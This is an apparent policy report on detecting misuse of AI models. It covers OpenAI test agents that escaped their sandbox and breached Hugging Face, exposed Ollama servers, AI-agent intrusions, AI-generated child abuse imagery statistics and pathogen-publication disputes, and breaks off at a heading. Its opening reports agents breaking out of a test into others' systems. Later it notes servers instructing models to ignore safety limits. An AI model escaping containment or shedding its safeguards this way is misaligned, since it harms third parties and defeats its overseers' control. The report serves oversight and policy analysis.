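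OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. An earlier page also might not have helped, given how staff responded to the one on 27 June. The rule that staff must pause the work when in doubt may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring.

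### Who has to report an AI incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody died or was injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

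The last of these reasons is debatable. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The exception for tests is part of that clause and applies to tests designed to bring out such deception, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. But the clause also requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which a prosecutor would struggle to show from stolen test answers.

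New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. It will require large developers to report an incident to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Its amended definition of an incident is close to California's, so it might not cover a similar intrusion either.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to report a wider range of incidents. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI has done so. If a signatory's model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send a first report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that the model was involved. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or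 the environment. The intrusion looks like a serious breach, though OpenAI could object that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never meant to release.

OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, faster than any of these rules would have required. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. But the disclosure was voluntary. KQED points out that only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed models escaping from tests, and that it may have happened to other developers too.

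All three rules depend on harm or a serious breach, so they probably would not have produced a report when it could have helped most. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents were already using Hugging Face accounts whose credentials someone had left exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, but a warning would have given Hugging Face more than six weeks to look for weaknesses. Lawmakers could require a prompt report, with a copy to the affected organisation, whenever a model under test enters someone else's systems without permission. A duty to report every odd test result would swamp any office receiving the reports.

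## Tracking the misuse of downloadable language models

OpenAI's records showed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A developer has no such records when a criminal downloads its model and runs it on his own computer. Others may still notice him if he rents a machine to run the model, leaves his files exposed or attacks someone who keeps logs. Each sees only a small part of the misuse, and together they see less than the developer of a closed model sees on its own service.

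### What download sites can count

A site that hosts models has records of how often people download each one and what altered versions they upload. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. It also points to thousands of text models that people had retrained specifically to disable the safeguards. For comparison, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face at more than 200,000.

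None of these figures shows how many criminals use the models. The download total rises whenever an automated system fetches a new copy, but not when one person passes the file to a hundred others. Someone who wants a model that never refuses may be a novelist or a security tester. The altered versions are still a useful warning, because once one is available, defenders should assume that attackers have a model that won't refuse.

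### Companies that run open models for customers

Many people lack the hardware for a large model and pay a hosting company to run it. That company can log requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. In June 2025, Google identified hackers from APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, using a program that posed as an image generator. Google calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, and Ukraine's computer emergency team calls it LameHug. While the victim typed in descriptions of pictures, the program sent requests to a language model on Hugging Face's service, and the model wrote commands for stealing documents. Hugging Face, unlike the model's developer, could see those requests.

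A host sees only its own customers, so an attacker who loses one account can move to another host or buy a computer. A host that rents out bare machines may also not know that a customer is running a model, whereas one that sells answers from a model handles every request. Large cloud companies that rent out machines host about 32% of the exposed model servers that researchers found in 2025.

### Scanning for exposed servers

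Researchers at the security firm SentinelOne and at Censys, which maps the internet, looked for computers running Ollama, a popular free program for using open models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of scanning found 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries. According to The Hacker News (2026), a little over 30% of them were in China.

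Most of these servers probably belong to careless owners, so their exposure is more an opportunity for misuse than evidence of it. A stranger can send requests to an exposed server without logging in, and the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half the servers also let the model use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems, so a stranger might be able to do more than generate text.

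The researchers found 201 servers with standard instructions telling the model to ignore safety limits, or about one in 870. They treat this as a minimum because they could read only the instructions that servers revealed in their responses. But some of the 201 owners may have had harmless reasons, and a criminal who leaves Ollama on its default setting never appears in a scan.

The scan is more useful for deciding whom to warn. About 23,000 persistent servers produced most of the activity, while 36% of all the servers appeared only once. A campaign to get owners to close their servers could start with the persistent ones. It would still miss some, since the researchers could not classify the network behind up to 19% of the servers. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three model families however SentinelLABS counted, so defenders can test those three to learn what a large share of these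 machines could do for an attacker.

### Malware that calls a model

Malware that queries a language model during an attack has to carry the prompts it sends. An analyst who captures a copy can often read those prompts in plain language and find the address of the service that answers them. If a company runs that service, it can cut off access, which may disable every copy of the malware at once.

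Google was able to disable the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). PROMPTSPY sent a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini, which returned instructions on where to tap. If the attacker had run an open model on their own server instead, Google would have had nothing to disable.

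In August 2025, the security company ESET announced PromptLock, ransomware that used a downloadable OpenAI model, running through Ollama, to write its malicious code. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, so it should not be counted as an attack. Security companies collect samples from public upload sites, which contain both researchers' experiments and criminals' work, so a sample is evidence of misuse only when somebody finds a victim.

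Investigators can learn even less from a malware sample when the attacker uses a model only before the malware runs. In May 2026 Google listed four malware families in which AI helped to hide malicious code. Two, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, called Gemini while running. The other two contained harmless-looking filler code that a model had apparently written in advance. In one case, the filler included 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight saving setting. Malware with prewritten filler doesn't need to call a model to hide its code, so there is no request to intercept.

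Google found criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw that let them bypass two-step login. The code had long, textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. Google concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped, and didn't believe it was Gemini. But the code's style can't show which model wrote it or where that model was running.

### Forums and decoys

Criminal forums show what people are selling and trying to buy, sometimes before anyone uses it. They are a poor guide to quantity, because sellers exaggerate and can offer the same model under several names, but they can still show what criminals want. The Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a trade in anonymous access to premium models, with intermediary services and automated systems for opening accounts. Some attackers evidently think the best commercial models are worth this trouble, even though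 they could download a weaker one for free.

A decoy server, or honeypot, looks like a poorly protected computer and records whoever attacks it. To pick out AI agents, researchers can plant text that a language model would follow and a conventional attack program would ignore, then check whether the reply comes faster than a person could type. In a trial of about three months that began in late 2024, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, recorded about 8 million attack attempts and identified eight likely agents. Agents have improved greatly since then, so that proportion is surely out of date. Decoys mostly attract people who attack anything they can find, so they would probably miss a spy targeting one particular government. They also rarely reveal which model an agent uses.

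### Files that attackers leave behind

Some of the most detailed evidence in 2026 came from attackers' mistakes. In August the Israeli security company Dream said it had recovered the complete workspace of a group of AI agents that had broken into the systems of an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* that the intrusion spread to connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

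Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates the intrusion to 1–4 July and describes 12 waves of attack, with up to eight agents working at once. Starting from one government website, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, took control of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They mostly used familiar techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, but worked faster than a person could, and on more systems at once.

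Blanchard and Satter (2026) report in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed hackers had combined manual work with AI agents against government bodies in July. Taiwan's cyber institute began issuing alerts on 20 July, 16 days after the intrusion ended, according to dates from the company Dream. The detailed counts also come from Dream, which declined to share its data with the reporters. The ministry did not mention China. Dream found operators' messages in the simplified characters used in mainland China, but Tenable notes that no second company has confirmed a link to the Chinese state.

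The attackers built their system with OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two free programs that give a language model tools and let it work through a long task. Neither is a language model, and people can connect such programs to closed or open models. Dream said the attackers used public AI models, which could mean downloadable models or paid services open to anyone. We therefore can't reliably count this attack as open-model misuse, even though it is unusually well documented.

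Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, has collected the logs that AI coding tools leave on attackers' machines. One Spanish-speaking hacker was looking for flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When his first model refused to help, he switched to an uncensored one, and his agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users. A company that offered only the first model would have seen only the refusal and might have counted it as a success for its safeguards.

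Such logs come mostly from people careless enough to expose them. They may also over-represent closed models, because Talos relies heavily on logs from tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which usually connect to commercial services. Talos often couldn't tell what the users were trying to do. One set of files appeared to belong to a legitimate researcher who had a company's permission to look for flaws and had catalogued more than 40.

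### Incident databases

Databases of AI incidents collect these scattered findings and make them easy to search, but they have all the gaps in the original reporting and can add mistakes. In July 2026, the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) described a man who had used DeepSeek's model to autonomously scan, exploit and compromise systems while Western services refused. The entry labels this summary as AI-generated.

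Tenable gives a more modest account, based on the original investigation by Palo Alto Networks. The hacker used DeepSeek to scan for weaknesses automatically, but he stole data from three systems and ran commands on 11 others by hand. Someone who read only the database entry would credit the model with break-ins that the hacker carried out himself. Palo Alto Networks found him only because he had accidentally exposed his workspace to the internet.

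One event can also be counted several times. The AI Incident Database correctly lists the Taiwan intrusion as a single incident with four reports, including Dream's own post and news stories that followed it. Counting reports would give four, though nearly all the detail comes from Dream.

### Why closed models dominate the record

A company that runs a closed model can follow an attack through its logs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* divides an operation that used Claude into six phases, from choosing the targets to handing over the results. Google saw the hacking group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits. Companies publish these findings partly to warn others and partly to show that they are policing their services. Nobody has equivalent logs for a model run on a private computer, so published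 cases understate the share of misuse that involves open models.

The size of the error is unknown, and modest assumptions about detection rates can greatly change the comparison between closed and open models. Suppose that published reports describe 100 cases of misuse with closed models and 10 with open ones. If closed developers catch half of all misuse and outsiders catch one in 20 cases involving open models, there are actually 200 cases of each. If outsiders catch one in five, there are only 50 open-model cases. The trade in accounts for premium models is a reason not to assume that the number of undetected open-model cases is enormous.

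The gap also distorts policy. A government that judged risk by published cases might pressure the companies that report most and ignore those that report nothing. This would give the reporting companies a reason to publish less.

### Estimating what two sources both miss

When two sources record the same kind of case, researchers can estimate the total number of cases from the overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. If one source finds 200 cases, another finds 150, and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 30, or 1,000, assuming the two sources find cases independently.

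1. The first source found 30 of the second source's 150 cases, or 20%.

2. If the second source's cases are typical, the first source also found about 20% of all cases.

3. Its 200 cases are therefore 20% of the total, which must be about 1,000. As a formula, the estimate is 200 × 150 / 30.

4. Together the sources found 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different cases, so about 680 are missing from both.

Even if every assumption holds, an overlap of only 30 is so small that chance could put the total anywhere from roughly 700 to 1,300.

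The second step requires the sources to be independent, meaning that a case in one source is as likely as any other case to appear in the other source. The invented examples below show what happens when this or another assumption fails.

| Situation | First source | Second source | Shared | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sources are independent | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
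| The second source copies 50 more cases from the first | 200 | 200 | 80 | 500 | 1,000 |
| One source mostly sees closed models, the other mostly open ones | 200 | 150 | 12 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Analysts recognise only half of the shared cases | 200 | 150 | 15 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Another 5,000 cases are invisible to both | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 | 6,000 |

Copying is a serious problem for incident databases because they draw on the same news stories and company reports, which increases their overlap and makes the record look more complete than it is. Attackers' carelessness has a similar effect, since someone who exposes his files to one investigator is more likely to be noticed by another. Comparing a closed developer's logs with a scan for open-model servers would make the record look less complete than it is, because the two would have hardly any cases in common.

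Analysts need technical detail to recognise that two reports describe the same case, and companies often withhold it. Trend Micro held leaked conversations showing that one group, helped by an AI agent, broke into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. A news story described what looked like the same activity, but Trend Micro could confirm the match only after a fuller report listed technical traces of the intrusion. Without those traces, analysts might have recorded the activity as the work of two groups.

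The last row of the table matters most for open models. An attacker who runs a model privately and uses it only to plan or write code may have almost no chance of appearing in either source, and the estimate doesn't cover such people, however carefully analysts match cases. A third source helps statisticians measure how much the other two depend on each other, but it can't reveal cases missing from all three. For now, an overlap estimate is best used to show that a database is missing many cases, not to count open-model misuse.

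### What developers can learn after release

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open models. They say that nobody can generally monitor such models centrally. The three problems that concern what happens after release are all about provenance, which means finding out where a model came from and how people have changed it.

The available methods for tracing models have large gaps. Developers can build a watermark, a hidden identifying signal, into a model, but ordinary changes such as compressing or retraining the model can make current watermarks undetectable. Using fingerprints to trace how all the models on a site the size of Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons with current methods. Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model still takes too much computation for large models. Casper and colleagues found no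 mention of provenance methods in the technical reports they examined, which included those for ten of the most downloaded model families.

With better provenance, investigators could identify which model a suspect had, but not what he did with it. Casper and colleagues leave misuse monitoring and incident reporting out of their paper because they limit it to technical safeguards specific to open models. Governments have not filled this gap. According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release and steers developers towards safeguards and documentation beforehand.

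The developer's best chance to observe misuse may come before the weights are released. Casper and colleagues suggest opening access in stages, so that a company can first offer the model through its own service, look for unexpected uses and adjust its plans. A patient criminal could wait for the download, but the trial would still show what careless users try first, and the company could warn their likely targets.

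### Privacy

Closer monitoring would cover many innocent people. By one of SentinelLABS' two classifications, 56% of the exposed servers were on the kind of network that serves both homes and businesses. People often run a model themselves to keep medical notes, legal papers or company secrets away from an outside firm. Hugging Face did so in July to keep the credentials in its attack logs private.

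Even a good monitor would mostly flag innocent people, because misuse is rare. Suppose a hosting company has a million customers, of whom 100 are criminals, and its monitor catches 90% of the criminals while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 criminals and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. If staff reviewed every flag, they would intrude on the private conversations of about 10,000 innocent customers to find the 90 criminals.

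Supporters of more monitoring can reply that misuse also violates privacy, as it did when the agents copied personnel records in Taiwan. They can add that a hosting company already receives its customers' requests, and that it can limit the intrusion by having software do the first check, deleting unflagged logs quickly and allowing staff to read a conversation only after several independent warnings. These are reasonable answers for hosting companies, provided customers know the rules.

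The arguments for monitoring are much weaker for private computers. Criminals would switch off any monitoring software that came with a downloaded model, so law-abiding users would bear most of the intrusion. Internet scans are less intrusive because they record only what a server reveals to any visitor. But they have still picked up some owners' instructions to their models. These instructions can be confidential, so researchers should store no more of them than they need.

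A bank or ministry can catch an attack, whichever model is behind it, by monitoring its own network for rapid password guessing or simultaneous scans of many systems. This doesn't require reading anyone's conversations with models at home. SentinelLABS recommends that owners protect model servers with logins and monitoring, like any other publicly accessible system. A login also keeps strangers from reading the owner's data or using the server for attacks.

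## Open image models and child abuse imagery

Generating images on a private computer is as hard to observe as running a language model on one. But people who make child abuse images often share or sell them, which gives hotlines, websites and the police a chance to find them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that traces such images and gets them removed, has monitored AI-made ones since early 2023, a longer record than exists for any other misuse of an open model.

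### Stable Diffusion and its training data

On 22 August 2022, Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions, and let anyone download the weights. Later that year Runway, which had helped build the model, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked the site to remove it as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request, according to the Hugging Face discussion page *Legal issue(s)*. Even if the site had removed version 1.5, earlier versions would have stayed in circulation.

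The developers had trained the model on parts of LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion online images and their captions. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel searched this index for child abuse images, mainly by comparing digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the search found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. The suspected cases make up less than one in a million entries, but a search that starts from known images will miss others.

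LAION, the non-profit behind the index, took it offline immediately. In August 2024 it published a version with more than 2,000 suspect links removed, as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports. This helped people training new models but did not affect existing ones. Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, had already called on legitimate sites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, according to Fortune (2023).

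Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, more than eight months after Thiel's report, and described this as the planned retirement of an old model. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports more than 6 million downloads in the previous month. Most of these surely had nothing to do with abuse. Another sharing site, Civitai, still offered the model and hundreds of variants. By 7 September somebody had put a copy back on Hugging Face, where the page showed 2.36 million downloads in November 2025.

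### Counting reports, images and videos

The increase in AI-made abuse imagery that the IWF recorded in 2025 depends heavily on what is counted. Reports containing realistic AI-made abuse images rose by 154%, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), but one report can lead to a single picture or a large collection. The number of images and videos together rose by 14%, to 8,029, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos alone rose by more than 26,000%, because analysts had found just 13 the year before.

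| Period | Reports | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | Nearly 3,000, on one forum in one month | |
| 2024 | 193 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | | 6,310 | |

The 2023 figure comes from a study of a single forum, so it can't be compared with the others. The 2024 figure for still images follows from the 14% rise, since 8,029 is 14% more than about 7,040, and nearly all of those 7,040 were stills. If the IWF counted both years the same way, still images fell by about a third in 2025 while videos rose sharply.

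The number of still images then rose sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that 6,310 were found in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That 2025 total is slightly lower than the IWF's annual figure. The half-year count is close to the total for all of 2024. It leaves out videos, so it doesn't show whether their number kept growing.

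Some of the growth may come from more searching. IWF analysts look for material themselves and follow up reports from the public, so extra staff time or one newly discovered collection can raise the total. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators produce large sets showing the same child. The total also leaves out AI-made pictures that analysts mistake for photographs. The glossy look that used to give many of them away is no longer a reliable sign, and analysts will probably make this mistake more often as models improve. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

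Children's own reports offer a partial check, because they don't depend on where analysts search. Report Remove, a British service, helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, about twice the pace of 2025, when it received 397 in the whole year, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the fakes may not involve AI, however, and more children are using the service. Its overall use grew by at least half in 2025, according to IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. The problem is probably growing, but more slowly than the children's reports suggest.

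AI-generated material still made up only 1% of the abuse images and about 5% of the videos the Internet Watch Foundation dealt with in 2025.

### The misleading American total

American companies must report suspected child abuse material on their services to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of reports connected with generative AI at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 increase came from Amazon, which submitted 1.1 million of that year's reports after scanning data it planned to use for training AI.

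Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains how a reporting form misled the public for half a year. The form had one checkbox for generative AI, which companies ticked for very different reasons. Amazon ticked it 380,000 times in the first half of 2025, and newspapers and politicians took these reports as evidence of a flood of AI-made images. Amazon later told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-made material. They were apparent matches with older images of real victims.

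The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying Amazon deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, producing "a high percentage of false positives". Amazon's reports also lacked the details police would need to act. Amazon says it warned NCMEC about this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If it ticked the same box on all of them, they made up almost half of the 2024 total as well.

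A better figure for 2025 comes from NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, which counts 182,000 reports in which somebody possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. This is less than 1% of the 21.3 million reports on all subjects. It is also a poor measure of abuse involving open models, because a person running Stable Diffusion at home appears in these figures only if they upload the result.

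Companies also fail to label much of the AI-made material they report. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-made images and videos, while companies had labeled just over 11,000. The annual totals therefore include many reports unrelated to AI-made images and may leave out others that involve them.

### Why matching misses new images

The standard way to find abuse images is to compare files with a list of known ones. Software turns each confirmed image into a hash, a short string of characters that identifies it. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, depends on how the picture looks, so it can also match a resized copy.

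NCMEC's analysts check an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list that companies use. By the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Matching is useful because offenders circulate the same files for years, and software can recognise the copies without anyone having to look at them again. More than half of the images that companies reported in 2025 were duplicates, and pictures of one child had appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

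A newly generated image isn't a copy of a known image, so its fingerprint isn't on the list. Once an analyst has confirmed it, matching can find later copies. But a generator can produce new images much faster than people can check them, and the person who made an image may never share it twice.

Victims can sometimes close part of this gap. Someone who has a copy of a faked picture of themselves can submit its fingerprint through NCMEC's Take It Down service, and participating sites can then block the picture. The service can't help a child who doesn't know the picture exists. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 requests, covering both real and faked images.

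### What classifiers add, and what false alarms cost

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to judge what a picture shows, so it can flag an image that nobody has reported before. Thiel used classifiers alongside matching and found many new candidates in LAION-5B, and outside organisations then checked the candidates. This checking was essential because false alarms can outnumber correct matches when the images are rare, as they can when a hosting company looks for a few criminals among its customers.

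Suppose people upload 100 million pictures a day to a large site, and one in 100,000 is a new abuse image. The site would then have 1,000 to find each day. It can set its classifier to flag anything slightly suspicious or only the clearest cases.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of abuse images caught | 90% | 60% |
| Share of innocent images flagged | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Abuse images caught | 900 | 600 |
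| Innocent images flagged | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Flags that are correct | 0.9% | 38% |
| Daily checking time, at 30 seconds per flag | 841 hours | 13 hours |

The share of correct flags is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of all pictures that are abusive, t is the share of abusive pictures caught and f is the share of innocent ones flagged. On the loose setting, checking the flags would take more than 100 people working eight-hour days. They would spend nearly all their time looking at innocent pictures, probably including family photographs. If the site sent every flag to the police unchecked, it could expose innocent parents to investigation and make urgent cases harder to find. NCMEC passed on more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025. On the strict setting, two people could check the flags, but the site would miss 400 abuse images a day instead of 100.

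A site can get much better results by searching where abuse is more common. If one in 100 pictures from previously reported accounts is abusive, about 90% of the flags on the loose setting would be correct. Searching only these accounts would miss first-time offenders, but reviewers would spend most of their time on real cases.

Reviewers also have to judge whether a picture shows a real child who needs help. If they mistake a photograph for an AI-made picture, the police may not look for the victim. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (IWF, 2026) says IWF analysts often recognise synthetic material only because they already know the victim it depicts.

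### Britain's ban on purpose-made tools

In most countries the police can act against an offender for possessing child abuse images, but Britain was the first to also outlaw AI models made to produce them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "child sexual abuse image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The Act became law on 29 April 2026 and applies to companies as well as individuals, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

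Police who seize a suspect's computer could use this offence to charge him even if they find the tool but no images. Companies that host models also have a reason to look for such tools, since they have much more to lose than an anonymous user. However, the offence targets models made or adapted for abuse, so an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion would probably fall outside it. Police also need some other reason to search a private computer.

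It is too early to judge the effect. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gives 29 June as the Act's expected start date, but in late August the official text still listed this offence as not in force. The Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), its police guidance on related offences covering tools for faking intimate images, only in October. Later IWF totals won't settle the matter either, because they also change with the amount of searching.

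The IWF says that AI-made abuse images are still legal in some EU member states. A proposed directive would outlaw them across the EU.

### Permission to test

Making or possessing a child abuse image is a crime in Britain, so a developer testing a model's safeguards might commit an offence if the model produced one. The UK government can now permit selected organisations to possess image-generators for purposes such as testing.

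This should help careful developers find failures before release, when they can still retrain the model or cancel its publication. The law permits testing but, as the IWF notes, does not require companies to test a model before release or to share the results, so the least careful developers can carry on as before. No published results yet show that permitting tests has made a model safer.

### Sharing sites, payment firms and app stores

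In April 2024 ten companies, including Stability AI, Civitai, Google and OpenAI, promised to follow child-safety principles drawn up by the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human, and agreed to limit the distribution of models that people use to make abuse material. Four months later Civitai was still offering Stable Diffusion 1.5. It told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if it saw evidence of misuse, so the companies had evidently not agreed on what counted as enough evidence.

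Payment companies had more influence. Under pressure from them, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, which people had used to make nonconsensual sexual images. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. These models were not specifically tools for child abuse, but the episode is the clearest evidence that such pressure can quickly change one site's rules while much of the material moves to another.

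Payment firms may do better against services that sell access to a generator, because these services need a way to collect money, while a free file can move anywhere. The IWF has found subscription sites of this kind, and IEEE Spectrum reports that many "undressing" services accepted credit cards. App stores can make such tools harder for schoolchildren to find, though not for anyone who knows how to install a model. There are no good figures on how much either measure reduces abuse.

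Removing individual images is easier to measure. NCMEC sent companies more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and the companies took the material down after an average of 2.6 days, long enough that a picture can spread widely. These figures cover all kinds of images.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has proposed tougher rules for websites that would cover AI-made material, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). In the same week, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) that pornography sites would have to use technology to find abuse material. If sites comply only by matching known files, they will still miss new images.

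### Finding offenders and victims

NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom investigators have identified as victims of AI-made abuse images since 2023. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. These cases are some of the best evidence that a response can work after prevention has failed, because parents, teachers and local police may be able to find such an offender regardless of how he got the model. But the figure counts victims, not convictions, and doesn't show what share of offenders the police catch.

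Prosecutors' chances also depend on the country. British law treats a realistic AI-made image like a photograph, so prosecutors don't need to prove that a real child was involved. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images in 2002, partly because making them had harmed no real child. Prosecutors there can still use obscenity law, and other laws may apply when a picture shows an identifiable child. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines what this difference means for investigators.

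The British approach also helps counter what the IWF calls the "deepfake defence", in which a person caught with a genuine photograph says that AI made it. That excuse is of little use if both kinds of image are illegal, though it could still affect the person's sentence or delay the search for a child.

### Safer data in later models

It still made sense to build later models more carefully after version 1.5 had spread. The Decoder reported in 2023 that version 2.0 was supposed to be safer because of changes to its training data. Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that it had used filtered data and other safeguards in models after version 1.5.

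These are mostly developers' own assurances, but what users chose partly supports them. Stanford's researchers called an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for explicit imagery, even though newer versions were available. If filtering had made no difference, users would have had less reason to stay with the old version. But this kind of prevention is limited, because releasing a safer model doesn't remove the older one from anyone's computer. Offenders can also retrain a filtered model, though with more difficulty.

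Careful design is most valuable when a new model can do something that older ones can't. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced still pictures, and in 2024, two years after its release, the IWF found only 13 realistic AI-made abuse videos. In 2025 it found 3,443. The IWF's totals don't show which models offenders used, or how many were open. But the developers of video models had known since 2023 how people were misusing image models, and they still had time to filter their data and test their safeguards before release.

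## Published pathogen research and the screening of DNA orders

Nobody can take back a published experiment, whereas a website can at least delete its copy of an image model. Biologists and security officials argued over publishing pathogen research three times between 2005 and 2018, and each time journals printed the research in full. But a reader who wants to act on a paper still needs biological materials, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check the order and the customer's identity.

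### Three disputes over what to print

In October 2005, *Science* and *Nature* published papers in which American researchers completed the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, and described rebuilding it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, had reviewed the work shortly beforehand and unanimously supported publication because it thought the findings would help scientists prepare for another pandemic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in the *New York Times* that releasing the genome was "extremely foolish", because it amounted to publishing the design of a weapon. They wanted international agreements to limit such publications and a crash programme to develop defences against new viruses.

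Six years later, in December 2011, the same board asked journals to publish the conclusions of research on H5N1 bird flu without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had studied what might let the virus spread between mammals. The board feared that misuse of the details could cause a catastrophe, and wanted the full papers to go only to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them.

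Many flu researchers replied that laboratories around the world needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured full publication after a delay. Nobody had a workable way to share the details with selected people in many countries. In March the board reviewed revised versions and voted for publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his paper abroad. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

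In January 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a paper by David Evans's team at the University of Alberta describing how it had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Critics such as Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, thought that a possible new vaccine did not justify spreading know-how that could bring smallpox back. Evans replied that the techniques were already known and that governments needed to accept that such work was possible. The journal's review committee agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. *Science* had rejected the paper, but that did not keep the method secret because *PLOS ONE* accepted it.

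### When publication helps defenders

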